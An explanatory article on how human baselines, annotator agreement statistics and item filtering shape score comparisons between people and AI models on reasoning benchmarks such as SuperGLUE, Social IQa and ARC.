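# Human Accuracy and Disputed Items in Reasoning Benchmarks

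## What human scores and disagreement rates measure

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions or puzzles, called *items*, that researchers use to compare how well AI models draw conclusions from given information. The *answer key* contains the answers that the benchmark's makers score as correct, which machine-learning papers often call gold labels. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. Many benchmarks also publish a score for people, the *human baseline*. It may be the average score of three volunteers, the score of a group's majority vote or the score of an expert panel, but it is always based on matches with the key.

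People and models can both lose points for reasons unrelated to how well they reason, because the answer key may be wrong or the item may have more than one defensible answer.

### From a score gap to a claim about ability

Researchers usually interpret the gap between human and model scores as a difference in ability. For *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models write puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new input. On a subset of 108 tasks, people solved 68.5% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the top-scoring model, solved 39.8%. Ma and colleagues concluded that current models have "fundamental deficiencies in abstract reasoning". The human participants were five computer-science PhD participants, five computer-science undergraduates and five undergraduates from other fields, and they had no time limit. In an appendix, the researchers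 caution against reading the human result as one universal human level.

People failed almost a third of these tasks. They scored 56.9% on puzzles that depend only on structure and 91.7% on puzzles that require outside knowledge, such as a code that turns letters into chemical elements. The failures are hard to interpret because several rules can fit the examples a solver sees, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that each puzzle has a unique solution, but only in the sense that its hidden rule gives exactly one output for each input. Given only that [1, 2] becomes [2, 4], a solver could double each number or add to each number its position in the list. For [5, 6], the first rule gives [10, 12] and the second gives [6, 8]. Further examples narrow the choice, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they narrow it to one rule.

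Other gaps are too large for this worry to matter. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 85 visual items. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. One of the three matched the key on 83 items (97.6%), so at most two items can have a key that this person could not match. Two items cannot explain a gap of 85 percentage points.

Claims that models have overtaken people rest on the same comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, divides the best model's score on each benchmark by the human baseline, so 105% means the model scored 5% above the baseline. It reports that leading systems now "meet or exceed" established human levels on several long-running tests, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. Suppose people score 80% on a benchmark and a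 model scores 84%, which is 105% of the baseline. If half of the 20 points people lost were on items with several defensible answers, the model could have outscored them without reasoning any better, just by choosing the answer marked correct in the key on a few more of those items.

### A disputed item: Ash retakes a test

Social IQa is a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday social situations. One item reads, "Ash redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed." The solver must choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud as a result.

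In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) collected five plausibility ratings for each option, on a scale from 1 to 5. The keyed answer is "accomplished", according to their poster.

| Option | Five ratings | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished (the key) | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
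| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

The keyed answer has the lowest rating of the three. With only five ratings per option, though, the order depends on very few people. If the two ratings of 2 for "accomplished" had been 5s, it would have tied with "proud" at 4.8. The item is open to objection whether or not "proud" is the right answer, because all three options average above the midpoint of the scale and nothing in the sentence about Ash rules any of them out. Someone who has to pick one must guess which of several reasonable feelings is keyed as correct. The key also rests on the judgment of a few people, since Social IQa set it by the majority choice of five annotators (people who label items for a dataset).

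The Ash question is a *disputed item*, meaning one that competent people answer differently from each other or from the key.

### What a wrong human answer can mean

A person who answers "proud" loses the point, and in the human baseline that lost point is indistinguishable from any other. Some lost points are slips, where the person knew the answer or would have seen it on a second look. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical trouble with the interface as typical sources of such errors. Slips lower the baseline below what people can do, and a benchmark designer can recover many of those points by giving people a reason to be careful and a chance to check their work.

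People also lose points on hard items, which have a correct answer that a more skilled or more patient person would have found. A benchmark needs such items to distinguish strong solvers from weak ones.

*Unsolvable items* have no single correct answer among the allowed options, so care and skill do not help people match the key. If careful people split evenly among three equally good options, a third of them will match the key. A model that chooses among the same options without knowing which one the key lists will also match it a third of the time, on average.

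An item's score is poor evidence for distinguishing these cases. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports human and model answers to 160 items that test abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. Human accuracy averaged 78.8% overall. It was 48.7% on items that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on items that at least three quarters answered correctly. Across items, human and model accuracy had a correlation of 0.67 after correcting for prompt length. The researchers take the shared errors as a sign that the models reason about the problems and have not simply memorised the answers.

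That may be right, but people and models would also both be marked wrong on items with a faulty key, or with two good answers where the key lists only the less popular one. An accuracy near 50%, roughly what guessing would give on these items, could come from people who had no idea or from people who were confident but evenly divided.

### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

Researchers can go beyond the average score by having several people label the same items and measuring how often they agree with one another, regardless of the answer key. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, starts with the simplest, the *agreement rate*. For two annotators, this is the fraction of items to which both give the same label.

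Two people who guess will also agree some of the time, and they will agree often if both lean heavily towards one label. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Multiplying the two annotators' rates of using each label and adding up the products gives $P_e$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below it.

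Suppose two annotators label 100 yes/no items and agree on 90 of them. If each says yes half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each says yes 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

| How often each says yes | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
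| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The counts help explain the drop. In the first row, the first annotator says no to fifty items, and the second agrees on forty-five of them. In the second row, the first annotator says no to ten items, and the second agrees on only five. The second pair is therefore much less dependable for picking out the rare "no" items, even though both pairs disagree on ten items. Studies of disputed items usually need the number of disagreements, so a kappa reported without the agreement rate is of limited use to them.

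Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, provided that every item gets the same number of ratings. For an item $i$ with $n$ ratings, of which $n_{ij}$ fall in category $j$, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of annotators who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

With three annotators and two labels, $P_i$ is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $P_o$ in Cohen's formula, and chance agreement is now the sum of each label's squared share of all ratings.

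Percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa can differ widely for the same set of labels. In *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators labeled 100 questions from the official Danish citizenship and residence tests as culturally sensitive or not, without answering them. A question was culturally sensitive if, roughly, it depended on knowledge of a particular culture or region. All three gave the same label on 84% of the questions, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.51).

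The annotators were unanimous on 84 of the 100 Danish questions and split two to one on the other 16, so their average agreement is (84 + 16/3) / 100, or 0.89. But 277 of the 300 ratings were "culturally sensitive", as one would expect of questions about Danish society, so chance agreement is 0.86. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance, 0.035, by the maximum possible, 0.14, which gives about 0.25. The Norwegian annotators in the same study were unanimous on only 65% of their items but had a higher kappa, 0.44, because their labels were more evenly mixed. Thellmann and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and is more reliable when one label dominates. It is 0.88 for the Danish questions.

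Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the side of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between annotators within items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if ratings were assigned to items at random. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings and any number of annotators. It can also give some disagreements more weight than others. For labels with no order, every mismatch counts equally. For numerical scales, disagreement is usually measured by the squared difference, so a 2 against a 5 counts nine times as much as a 4 against a 5.

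The fifteen ratings of the Ash item can illustrate alpha, though they are far too few to estimate anything. The average squared difference between two ratings of the same option is 3.4 for "relieved", 4.6 for "accomplished" and 0.4 for "proud", which makes $D_o$ 2.8. The average between any two of the fifteen ratings is 2.91, so ratings of the same option differ almost as much as ratings in general. Alpha is therefore only about 0.04, even though "proud" never got less than a 4. If the item had a fourth, implausible option such as "hungry" and all five raters gave it a 1, alpha would rise to about 0.66, even though the raters would still disagree just as much about the other three options.

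Researchers often attach words such as "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa and alpha. James points out that these thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores from different measures are not always comparable. The "hungry" example suggests that scores from the same measure are not always comparable across two benchmarks either, if one has more silly options.

### Why people disagreed

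All of these statistics depend only on the labels. For the pair of annotators who agreed on 90 items out of 100, the ten disagreements could be mistakes by a tired annotator, hard items that only one of them could solve, or questions like the one about Ash. The agreement rate is 0.90 and kappa is 0.80 in all three cases, and no other statistic computed from the same labels can distinguish them. Agreement also doesn't make an answer correct. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines, by pushing everyone towards the same superficial judgment.

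Finding out why annotators disagree takes more than their labels. *VariErr NLI* (2024) also collected explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained each label they gave and later judged whether the explanations were valid. If an annotator rejects their own explanation for a label, the label is probably an error. If explanations for two different labels are both judged valid, the item plausibly has two valid answers.

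Even with such data, the diagnosis depends on what counts as the truth. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) contains two statistical analyses of annotation error. The first measures error against the group's consensus label, and the main source of item-level error is ambiguity in the items. The second measures error against each annotator's own evaluation of their answers, and most of the disagreement comes from stable habits of individual annotators. On the second view, collecting more or better labels would not remove the disagreement.

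## How benchmark designers measure human accuracy

To produce a human baseline, benchmark designers draw a sample of items, recruit and train people, collect and combine their answers, and score the result against the answer key. Designers can reasonably make different choices at each step, and those choices can change the score by several points.

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) traced these choices in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* for two benchmarks that were prominent in early claims of superhuman language understanding. SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight scored tasks and two diagnostic tests in English. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph.

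The table lists the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The last column gives the top score on each task among the five models that led the public ranking in early 2023. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

| Task | What the solver decides | Items people answered | Full test set | Human baseline | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no | 100 | 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
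| CommitmentBank | Whether a speaker believes a claim | 100 | 250 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 100 | 500 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Which candidate answers about a paragraph are true | 166 | 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a statement about a news article | 10,000 | 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
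| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 300 | 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 146 | 146 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

CommitmentBank, MultiRC and ReCoRD use F1 scores, which penalise both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. The other scores are accuracies. Models outscored humans on six of the ten tests, which include two diagnostic tests.

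### Drawing the sample

For five of the ten SuperGLUE tests, the human baseline comes from just 100 items. A score from a random sample of $n$ items has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share answered correctly. A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

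On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, and the best model scored 92.4% on all 3,245. The 3.4-point gap is about one standard error of the human score, so it could be due entirely to which 100 questions people happened to get. That explanation doesn't work for MultiRC, where people answered the full test set and still scored 7.8 points lower than the best model.

The formula assumes that items are independent draws, and often they aren't. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tested people on 367 multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. They scored 93.5%, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. But the questions came from only 20 texts, and a reader who misunderstands a story may miss several questions about it, so the real uncertainty is larger.

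The human score also depends on the mix of items tested. In *RVG-Bench* (2026), the solver has to find the part of a video that answers a question, and the score is the overlap with the part marked in the answer key. The designers tested people on 160 questions that need one reasoning step and 40 that need several. People averaged 68.5 on the first kind and 52.4 on the second, or 65.3 overall. Judging from the model scores, multi-step questions make up about 16% of the full benchmark, compared with 20% of the human sample. Reweighting for that would raise the human score only slightly, to 65.9. The correction would be larger if the two kinds of question differed more in difficulty or if the sample's mix differed more from the benchmark's.

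### Recruiting and training people

The standard error above measures the uncertainty from the choice of items. The choice of people adds more uncertainty, which can be much larger. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four people carried out tasks on websites. Their first-attempt success rates on the unmodified tasks were 88.6%, 82.9%, 74.3% and 60.0%. Some of this spread may come from chance or from differences in task difficulty, because the percentages are consistent with 35 tasks per person, which would give each rate a standard error of about 7 points, and the four may not have had equally difficult tasks. Still, a designer who hired only one of them could have published a human baseline of 60% or 89%, depending on the person.

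On repeat attempts, the same people's average success rate rose from 76.4% to 80.7%, and practice narrowed the range of their scores to between 74.3% and 85.7%. The person with the lowest first score gained the most.

SuperGLUE's designers trained crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) before measuring their accuracy on six of the benchmark's ten tests. The workers practised on 30 items with the answers available. Only those who completed five practice assignments and scored at or above the median could take the real test, so the baseline describes the better half of the trained workers. For RTE, SuperGLUE reused the human score that Nangia and Bowman (2019) had measured for its predecessor, GLUE, in *Human vs. Muppet*. They screened workers less strictly. Their workers saw 20 practice items and needed 65% to qualify. They kept this threshold low on purpose because the platform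 couldn't stop workers from changing their practice answers after seeing the correct ones.

Practice screens out careless workers and also teaches people the conventions of the answer key. One GLUE task is to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, which depends heavily on how strictly one interprets "the same". Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that fitted the existing labels. After 20 practice examples, people matched the key on 80.4% of items. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, matched it on 89.3% after training on 364,000 examples, but on only 77.8% when Nangia and Bowman trained it on 1,000. Much of BERT's lead on this task therefore came from learning the key's conventions from many more examples.

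Expertise can help as well. On CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, crowdworkers scored 66.4 and an earlier group of linguistics PhD students scored 71.3. Scores are correlations with the answer key, multiplied by 100, so 0 is no better than chance. The two groups answered different samples, so part of the 4.9-point difference may be sampling error.

Hourly pay across the SuperGLUE and SQuAD tests ranged from $3.60 for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the six tests that SuperGLUE's designers ran themselves. RTE paid $17, SQuAD 1.1 paid $9 and SQuAD 2.0 paid $10.50. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the human scores. This is plausible, but nobody gave the same items to workers at two different pay rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers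 report the number of participants, their qualifications and the recruitment method. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a human baseline represents experts, motivated amateurs or people rushing through a badly paid job.

### Collecting the answers

Time limits can change a human score more than any other condition. SQuAD 1.1 advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes, and SQuAD 2.0 asked them to spend a minute on each. Pang and colleagues used a time limit to find questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They gave five people 40 seconds with the text and 5 seconds to choose an answer. They labeled a question "hard" if most of the five got it wrong, and 49.9% of the questions in the final benchmark were hard. When other people answered a sample of the hard questions without a time limit, their majority vote matched the answer key on 89.1%.

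The rules on tools also affect what a score means. *Seek-and-Solve* (2026), a test of reasoning from clues in everyday images, let six undergraduates search the web for facts, such as the location of a landmark they had recognised, but did not let them use language models or reverse image search. They would probably have scored lower without web access, and a model tested without a search tool faces different conditions from theirs.

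Designers must also decide whether to let people object to an item, as someone might to the question about Ash. After each question, Pang and colleagues asked whether it was answerable and unambiguous.

### Combining the answers

With several answers to each item, designers can report *individual accuracy*, the average share of items that one person gets right, or *majority-vote accuracy*, the share on which the group's most common answer matches the key. The second is often much higher. Suppose five people answer a two-option item independently and each has an 80% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

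$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 \approx 0.942$$

Five people who are each right 80% of the time thus produce a majority vote that is right about 94% of the time. The gain depends on most people being right about that particular item:

| Chance that one person matches the key | Majority of three | Majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
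| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Voting removes occasional slips. It doesn't help where people split evenly, and it makes matters worse where most people disagree with the key.

Two benchmarks with the same individual accuracy can have different majority-vote accuracies. Suppose individual accuracy is 80% on both. On the first, each person has an 80% chance of answering any item correctly, so a majority vote of five people is correct on 94% of items. On the second, everyone gets the same 60% of the items right, and people split evenly on the remaining 40%. A majority vote of five is correct on only 80% of these items, because voting can't improve on the items everyone gets right and is still correct only half the time on the items that split people evenly.

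SuperGLUE used both methods. Most of its human scores come from majority votes of five workers (four for MultiRC), but the WiC score is the average of four individuals' scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. WiC is also the only scored task in the table where the human baseline was low and models still scored below it. If the errors on WiC were independent slips, a majority vote of five might have scored around 94%, and the models would have been much further behind.

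A small experiment suggests that many of the errors were not slips. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 participants to judge six WiC items. The majority answer matched the key on three of the six (50%), and 52% of individual answers matched it, so majority voting does not always improve accuracy on real benchmark items. One item asked whether "fall" has the same sense in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". The key marks the senses as the same, but 17 of the 24 people who answered thought they were different. Six items are too few to show how common such cases are in WiC, and these six involve especially fine distinctions of sense.

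The reported figure also falls when more people must agree. For *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025), three people checked whether generated test items met various requirements. By majority vote, 95.4% of the items passed, but only 87.7% passed if all three had to approve. The human scores for the ARC puzzles, which are abstract grid problems, use a more lenient rule that counts a puzzle as solved if someone in a small group solves it.

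### Scoring against the key

For SQuAD 1.1, the designers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one person's answer as the human prediction and used the others as the correct answers. Under exact match, the strictest measure, someone who highlights "in 1998" when everyone else highlighted "1998" is marked wrong. A model trained on many SQuAD answers can learn how much text people usually highlight. Tedeschi and colleagues think the human score on SQuAD 1.1 is probably too low. For SQuAD 2.0, the designers took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. In exact match, the best models of the time led people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 points on the second. The change in scoring method may explain only part of this difference, because SQuAD 2.0 also includes unanswerable questions.

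Sometimes the answer key makes a perfect score impossible for anyone who answers consistently. On one MultiRC question, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a person who gives both the same label is marked wrong on one of them.

When test-takers' answers also determine the answer key, the same answers can yield several human scores. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses picture puzzles from primary-school exams in Zambia and India. Three adults answered each puzzle, and their majority answer became the verified answer. They were unanimous on 658 of the 701 puzzles in the final set and split two to one on the other 43. Huti and colleagues took the unanimous share, 94%, as the level a model should reach to be useful in classrooms.

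Individual accuracy on the same sheets is (658 + 43 × 2/3) / 701, or 98%. Majority-vote accuracy is 100%, because the majority vote determined the answer key. The best model scored 78%, which is 16, 20 or 22 points below human accuracy, depending on which of the three human scores one uses.

For *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about industrial machines, independent solvers rechecked corrected items without seeing the stored answers. The researchers say this is not a measurement of human accuracy, because that would require people to attempt the items and the benchmark's own grader to score them. The recheck can show that people are able to solve an item, but not how often they do.

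### Filtering items before measuring

Many designers remove items that people disagreed on or got wrong, and measure human accuracy only on the rest. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%). They kept a question if a majority of validators chose the same answer and a majority rated it answerable and unambiguous. Three new people then answered each question in a sample. Their majority vote scored 93.5% (89.1% on hard questions and 97.0% on easy ones), and they marked 98.5% of questions as answerable and unambiguous.

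Nobody measured human accuracy on the 883 discarded questions, and some of them had no majority answer to score against. If people had matched an answer key on half of the discarded questions, the score over all 7,620 would have been 88.5% instead of 93.5%. If they had done no better than guessing, at 25%, it would have been 85.6%.

A benchmark needs items with clear answers, so there is good reason to discard disputed questions. But discarding every item that a human tester misses necessarily pushes the human score towards 100%. For example, suppose a benchmark starts with 1,000 two-option items. Each person has a 95% chance of matching the answer key on 800 of them and a 50% chance on the other 200, which are disputed. Individual accuracy is therefore 86%. If three people answer every item and any item that at least one of them misses is discarded, an average of 686 clear items and 25 disputed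 ones remain.

New people score about 93% on the surviving 711 items. This is higher than on the unfiltered set because disputed items now make up only 3.5% of the total, down from 20%. The original three people score exactly 100%, because the filter removed every item that any of them got wrong and kept those they got right by luck. If the designers report this score instead, human accuracy rises by 7 points without any improvement in the items or the people.

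Nangia and Bowman's workers averaged 87.1 across GLUE's nine tasks, and 93.7 on the items where all five workers had agreed. Both scores come from the same workers' answers, so the 6.6-point rise reflects the removal of both unclear items and individual slips.

Some designers filter all the way to a perfect score. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, built a benchmark of 926 geometry problems and discarded every problem that their annotators failed to solve correctly. Those annotators' accuracy on the final set is 100% by construction. The filter may not have changed much in this case, though. Only 56.0% of candidates survived, but 41.5% failed because of invalid or unclear diagrams and just 1.1% because of the question. (A candidate rejected for its diagram could also have had a bad question, which would not show up in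 these figures.)

*Keep It in Mind* (2026), a benchmark on spatial memory in first-person video, also used the same people to filter questions and measure human accuracy. Three experts answered 985 questions, and the designers reworded or excluded those with significant disagreement. The experts averaged 91.0% accuracy on the retained questions. The designers offer this figure as an upper-bound reference for models, but it depends on how much disagreement they counted as significant, and a stricter threshold would have raised it.

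A weak filter can leave many disputed items in a benchmark. For *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) discarded test items on which the five annotators had no majority answer, so an item could stay if only three agreed. The question about Ash passed this filter. Three new workers then answered 900 items from each of the two test sets, and the human scores were 87% and 84%. Sampling error could explain the difference. In describing the test, Sap and colleagues do not say whether these scores are individual averages or majority votes. Either way, people missed about one in seven of the items that remained.

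Several recent benchmarks report how many candidate items they dropped because of disagreement. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) contains questions with more than one correct option, and *UrduMMLU* (2026) contains exam questions in Urdu. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) asks questions about real datasets, and *TWIST* (2026) tests memory in conversations.

| Benchmark | Candidates reviewed | Dropped for disagreement or ambiguity | Share dropped |
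| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SATA-BENCH* | 1,650 | 47 | 2.8% |
| Visual Reasoning Benchmark | 745 | 34 | 4.6% |
| *UrduMMLU* | 17,565 | 1,611 | 9.2% |
| QuALITY | 7,620 | 883 | 11.6% |
| *Data Analysis in the Wild* | 1,840 | 354 | 19.2% |
| *TWIST* | 200 | 39 | 19.5% |

These shares are poor estimates of how common disputed items are, because the candidates had already passed through different checks and the rules for dropping them differed. *MOSAIC* (2026), another benchmark on conversational memory, shows the effect of the rule. Three annotators reviewed 70 items that an automated check had rejected, and the designers excluded an item only if all three called it invalid. That restored 44 items. The annotators individually accepted 35, 36 and 46 of the 70, so requiring all three to approve would have restored at most 35. *PAC Bench* (2025), which covers physical properties that matter for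 robots, requires unanimity but releases the disputed items separately so other researchers can examine them.

Filtering can also change what a benchmark tests. The two annotators for *TWIST* agreed on nearly all items of two types, but on only 36 of the 74 "contradicting" items. The designers dropped 36 contradicting items and three others, which cut the contradicting share of the benchmark from 37% to 24%. The annotators' kappa rose from 0.565 to 0.851, partly because fewer of the items they found difficult to judge remained.

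*RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, gives some idea of how humans score when there is little filtering of this kind. Its designers relied mainly on automatic checks and removed only two items for unresolved ambiguity. When annotators checked a sample of 200 questions, their majority judgment matched the key on 86.3%, and they flagged 13.2% as ambiguous. Neither figure is a whole number of questions out of 200, so the exact counts are unclear. The researchers attribute the disagreement to remaining reasoning difficulty, but the ambiguity flags suggest that the wording of some questions was at fault.

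Designers also filter for questions that models get wrong, which widens the gap between human and model accuracy by lowering the models' scores. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a visual benchmark about architecture, the designers first kept 1,013 questions that the screening models answered correctly at most half the time. Two researchers then kept only those they judged people could solve. This selection partly builds in a gap between people and models similar to the screening models, regardless of how well each group answers architectural questions in general.

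*SuperGLUE*'s designers did something similar with whole tasks. They excluded a paraphrase task on which BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%, and a pronoun task on which people scored only slightly higher, 94.9 to 91.0. On the eight tasks they kept, people averaged 89.8 at launch and the best BERT-based system averaged 71.5. This 18-point gap comes from tasks the designers had chosen partly because people did much better than models on them.

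## Solved by someone or solved by most people: the ARC puzzles

An average score shows how often people match the answer key, but not whether each item can be solved by at least one person. To check that, designers can give each item to several people and calculate the share of items solved by at least one of them, or by some other small minimum number. This *solved-by-someone rate* can be close to 100% even when most people fail most items.

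Suppose each person has a probability $p$ of solving an item and $n$ people try it independently. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 30% of people can solve an item, a group of ten will include at least one solver 97% of the time. On a benchmark of such items, the average human score would be 30%, but about 97% of the items would be solved by at least one person in a group of ten.

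People cite both kinds of figure in arguments about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019.

### How an ARC task works

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must infer the rule and then draw the output for a new input, cell by cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and have up to ten colors. In one task, the solver must crop the input to a framed area, rescale the colored shapes and place each one in the hole that matches it. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge.

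Because solvers draw their answers, lucky guesses almost never succeed. Even a 3-by-3 grid has a billion possible colorings. But if ten people guess at random on a four-option question, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will be right. A single correct grid is therefore good evidence that a person can work out the answer in the key from the examples.

Passing the solved-by-someone test is much weaker evidence that the keyed answer is the only good one. If two rules fit the examples equally well and people choose evenly between them, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one person in a group of ten will match the key. The test can detect a key that nobody can reach, but most items with two defensible answers will pass it.

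### H-ARC: about ten people per task

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the original benchmark's 800 public tasks, 400 for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. Most workers got five random tasks, so an average of 11.8 people tried each training task and 10.3 tried each evaluation task. Workers had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was correct.

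| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy, first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average accuracy, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average accuracy, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Of the 800 tasks across both sets, 790 (98.8%) were solved by at least one person. This figure combines many people's results, since nobody attempted more than a handful of tasks. On the evaluation set, about a third of the workers solved every task they tried and a sixth solved none.

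The averages are uncertain because 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation group left some tasks unfinished. The evaluation average would be 55.9% if they had failed all of the missing tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. The workers earned $10 plus a possible $1 bonus, and LeGris and colleagues note that different pay or time pressure might have produced different averages. They consider the solved-by-someone rate a more durable measure because it reflects what people can do and depends less on how hard a particular group of workers tried.

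Five training tasks and five evaluation tasks went unsolved. LeGris and colleagues note that this doesn't prove they are unsolvable. If one person in five can solve a task, the chance that ten people all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only solve rates above about 26%.

Chance alone could also leave about ten of the 800 tasks unsolved. If 90 of the tasks were ones that a fifth of people can solve, about ten of those would have no solver in a group of ten, and about 60 would have fewer than three. LeGris and colleagues found at least three solvers for more than 90% of tasks, which is consistent with there being that many hard ones. The ten unsolved tasks may therefore all be sound, or some may have a mistaken answer key. The number of solvers is not enough to determine which.

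Wrong answers might show whether a task is ambiguous or only hard. If a task has two good readings, many people should submit the same "wrong" grid, but if it is only hard, their wrong grids should vary. LeGris and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different wrong grids by the number of all submitted grids. On evaluation tasks, this measure had a correlation of −0.88 with the success rate. But correct grids count in the denominator, so the measure falls automatically as more people succeed. The correlation doesn't show whether wrong answers clustered on any of the hardest tasks.

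One puzzle in a more recent benchmark barely passed this kind of test. For *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) created 200 puzzles in the ARC format based on real-world things such as melting ice and burning candles, and gave each to at least six undergraduates. Only one of six solved a puzzle based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. The designers kept it, though they call it a little "far-fetched" and acknowledge that some irregular lines in the grids might suggest more than one answer. They argue that people prefer straight lines, which would leave only one answer. When several rules fit the examples, they hold that the key should follow the one most natural to people. The one correct solution shows that a person can find the keyed answer, but it is poor evidence that most people would find that answer the most natural.

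### ARC-AGI-2: two solvers per task

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that now runs the benchmarks and calls the original version ARC-AGI-1. For years, the main human reference for its private tasks was the scores of two people, 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, write that this passed the "nominal human baseline". The 88% was about ten points below the two testers' scores and well above the online workers' averages, although those averages came from different tasks.

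Chollet and colleagues list the lack of consistent human testing among the faults of the first version of ARC. For ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, they tested 407 people in person in 90-minute sessions. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 8,277 of the attempts (62%) succeeded. The pool of tasks included many that the designers later dropped.

A candidate task qualified only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, so these could qualify even if nobody solved all of their grids. Chollet and colleagues report that each task in the final benchmark was solved by at least two testers.

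The two-solver rule is stricter than requiring one solver, but hard tasks can still pass it. With ten testers, the chance of at least two solvers is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^9$$

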